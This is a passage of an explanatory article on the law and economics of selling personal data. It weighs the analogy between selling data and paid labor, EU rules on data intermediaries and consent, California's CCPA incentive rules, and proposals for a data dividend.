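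The menu would resolve the objection to Meta's fee, because people could refuse tracking without paying. It would only partly resolve the ANPD's objection. Refusing an iris scan was also free, and the board still thought that the payment for accepting one compromised people's consent. The menu differs mainly in degree, since a few euros a month for a browsing history puts much less pressure on people than half a month's minimum wage for a scan. The proposal would also exclude sensitive data from the market.

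### Are data like labor?

Heidhues and colleagues reply to the rights-based objection with the example of a digger driver on a road crew. Europeans have a right to move freely, but the driver has to stay in the digger during working hours. The driver can climb down at any time, but will lose pay or the job for doing so. If financial pressure of this kind always violated a fundamental right, they argue, employment would be illegal. Societies allow employment because labor law bans child labor and indentured servitude, sets safety standards, requires overtime pay and protects unions. They think similar rules could make data markets acceptable.

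This is a good reply to the claim that payment always makes consent worthless. Most people depend on their wages far more than they would depend on money from a platform.

The comparison with paid work is weaker for data that people can't take back. A digger driver stops work at the end of the day and can resign, but someone who has sold an iris scan can't change their irises. A permanent license to use personal data is closer to indentured servitude, which labor law forbids, than to an ordinary job. Limiting how long buyers may store data, as Heidhues and colleagues suggest, would make selling it more like an ordinary job.

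Enforcement is also harder for data, because neither a seller nor a regulator can easily find every copy of a location record, whereas the driver knows how long the shift lasted and an inspector can visit the site. One person's sale of data can also expose people who refused to sell, while the driver's shift doesn't restrict anyone else's movement.

Unlike data protection law, labor law doesn't require proof that a worker agreed freely, and an employer can't escape the safety rules by getting the driver to sign them away. European privacy authorities generally doubt that employees, who may fear for their jobs, can freely consent to their employer's use of their data. If the analogy is right, regulators should spend less effort judging whether a seller's consent was free and more setting terms that nobody can waive, such as deletion dates and limits on resale.

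### Who may act for the sellers

Google and Meta could run the three-option menu themselves, but a small website would need an intermediary. The EU tried to encourage intermediaries with the Data Governance Act, which has applied since 2023. Heidhues and colleagues say that companies stay out because the act prohibits intermediaries from profiting from trade in data, which leaves them without a business model. An intermediary can charge for its service, so a market-maker could take a fee for each sale, but it can't use the data for its own purposes, such as building a business on analyzing its members' records.

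According to Heidhues and colleagues, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prevents people from delegating their privacy choices to a third party, although software that carries out a person's instructions may be acceptable. An example of such an instruction is "Sell my shopping history to any shoe company that pays €2 and deletes it within a month", whereas "Get me the best deal you can" leaves the choice to the software. A data union that bargains for its members would probably need each member's consent to the deal it had reached. Aperjis and Huberman's market could have a similar problem, since patients choose their terms before the buyers are known.

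People can also withdraw consent under the GDPR at any time. This makes selling safer for patients, but it can bring back the selection bias that a buyer paid extra to avoid. Suppose the drug company has bought 200 randomly chosen records, and 50 of those patients have the condition. If 20 of the 50 later become worried and withdraw, the rate in any new analysis of the remaining records will be 17 percent instead of 25.

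The Commission proposed looser rules for intermediaries in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The proposal would lift some restrictions on their business models and make registration voluntary. It would also repeal the Data Governance Act and move its surviving provisions into the Data Act. The package was still a proposal in February 2026, and it needs approval from the European Parliament and the member states. Heidhues and colleagues consider it an improvement but not a full solution, because it doesn't set up trade between platforms and users willing to sell their data.

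### California's rules and the data dividend

The California Consumer Privacy Act, in force since 2020, explicitly allows a business to offer people money or a better price for letting it collect, keep or sell their data. People must opt in and can leave at any time, and the terms must not be unjust, unreasonable, coercive or usurious. If people who refuse get a worse price, the difference must be reasonably related to what the data are worth to the business, which must publish an estimate of that value and explain how it was calculated.

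The state's regulations give the example of a music service with a free version and a $5-a-month version, where only paying customers can stop the company from selling their data. This arrangement is unlawful discrimination unless the $5 is reasonably related to the value of the data. A company that earned $1 a month from each customer's data would find that hard to show. Similarly, a supermarket that removes shoppers from its loyalty program because they won't let it sell their data has to show that the lost discounts match what the data are worth.

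The rule limits how much a company can penalize people for refusing, which is the part of pay or consent that troubled the European authorities. It does less for people who sell their data, because the limit depends on the data's value to the business rather than the seller's loss of privacy, and companies do not have to offer any payment. A published estimate of the data's value might still help sellers bargain.

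A *data dividend* would pay people without requiring them to sell their data. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called for one in 2019, saying that consumers should share in the wealth created from their data, but he did not say how much it would pay or how the state would fund it. The former presidential candidate Andrew Yang used the term differently in 2020, when he founded the Data Dividend Project to organize people to claim payment collectively.

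If the government taxed companies and paid everyone an equal share, nobody would have to give up privacy to get the money, so the rights-based objection would disappear. But the payment would be small. A 5 percent levy on the €30–45 billion that Google and Meta may earn in Europe would come to about €3–5 a year for each EU resident. The scheme also wouldn't compensate the people who lose most, or give a company any reason to leave a particular person's data alone.

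Judging from the United States, legal barriers are unlikely to be the main reason data markets are small. Datacoup could lawfully pay people in New York for their data in 2014, and its problem was a lack of buyers. Looser European rules would let more companies try, but they would still need buyers for the data.
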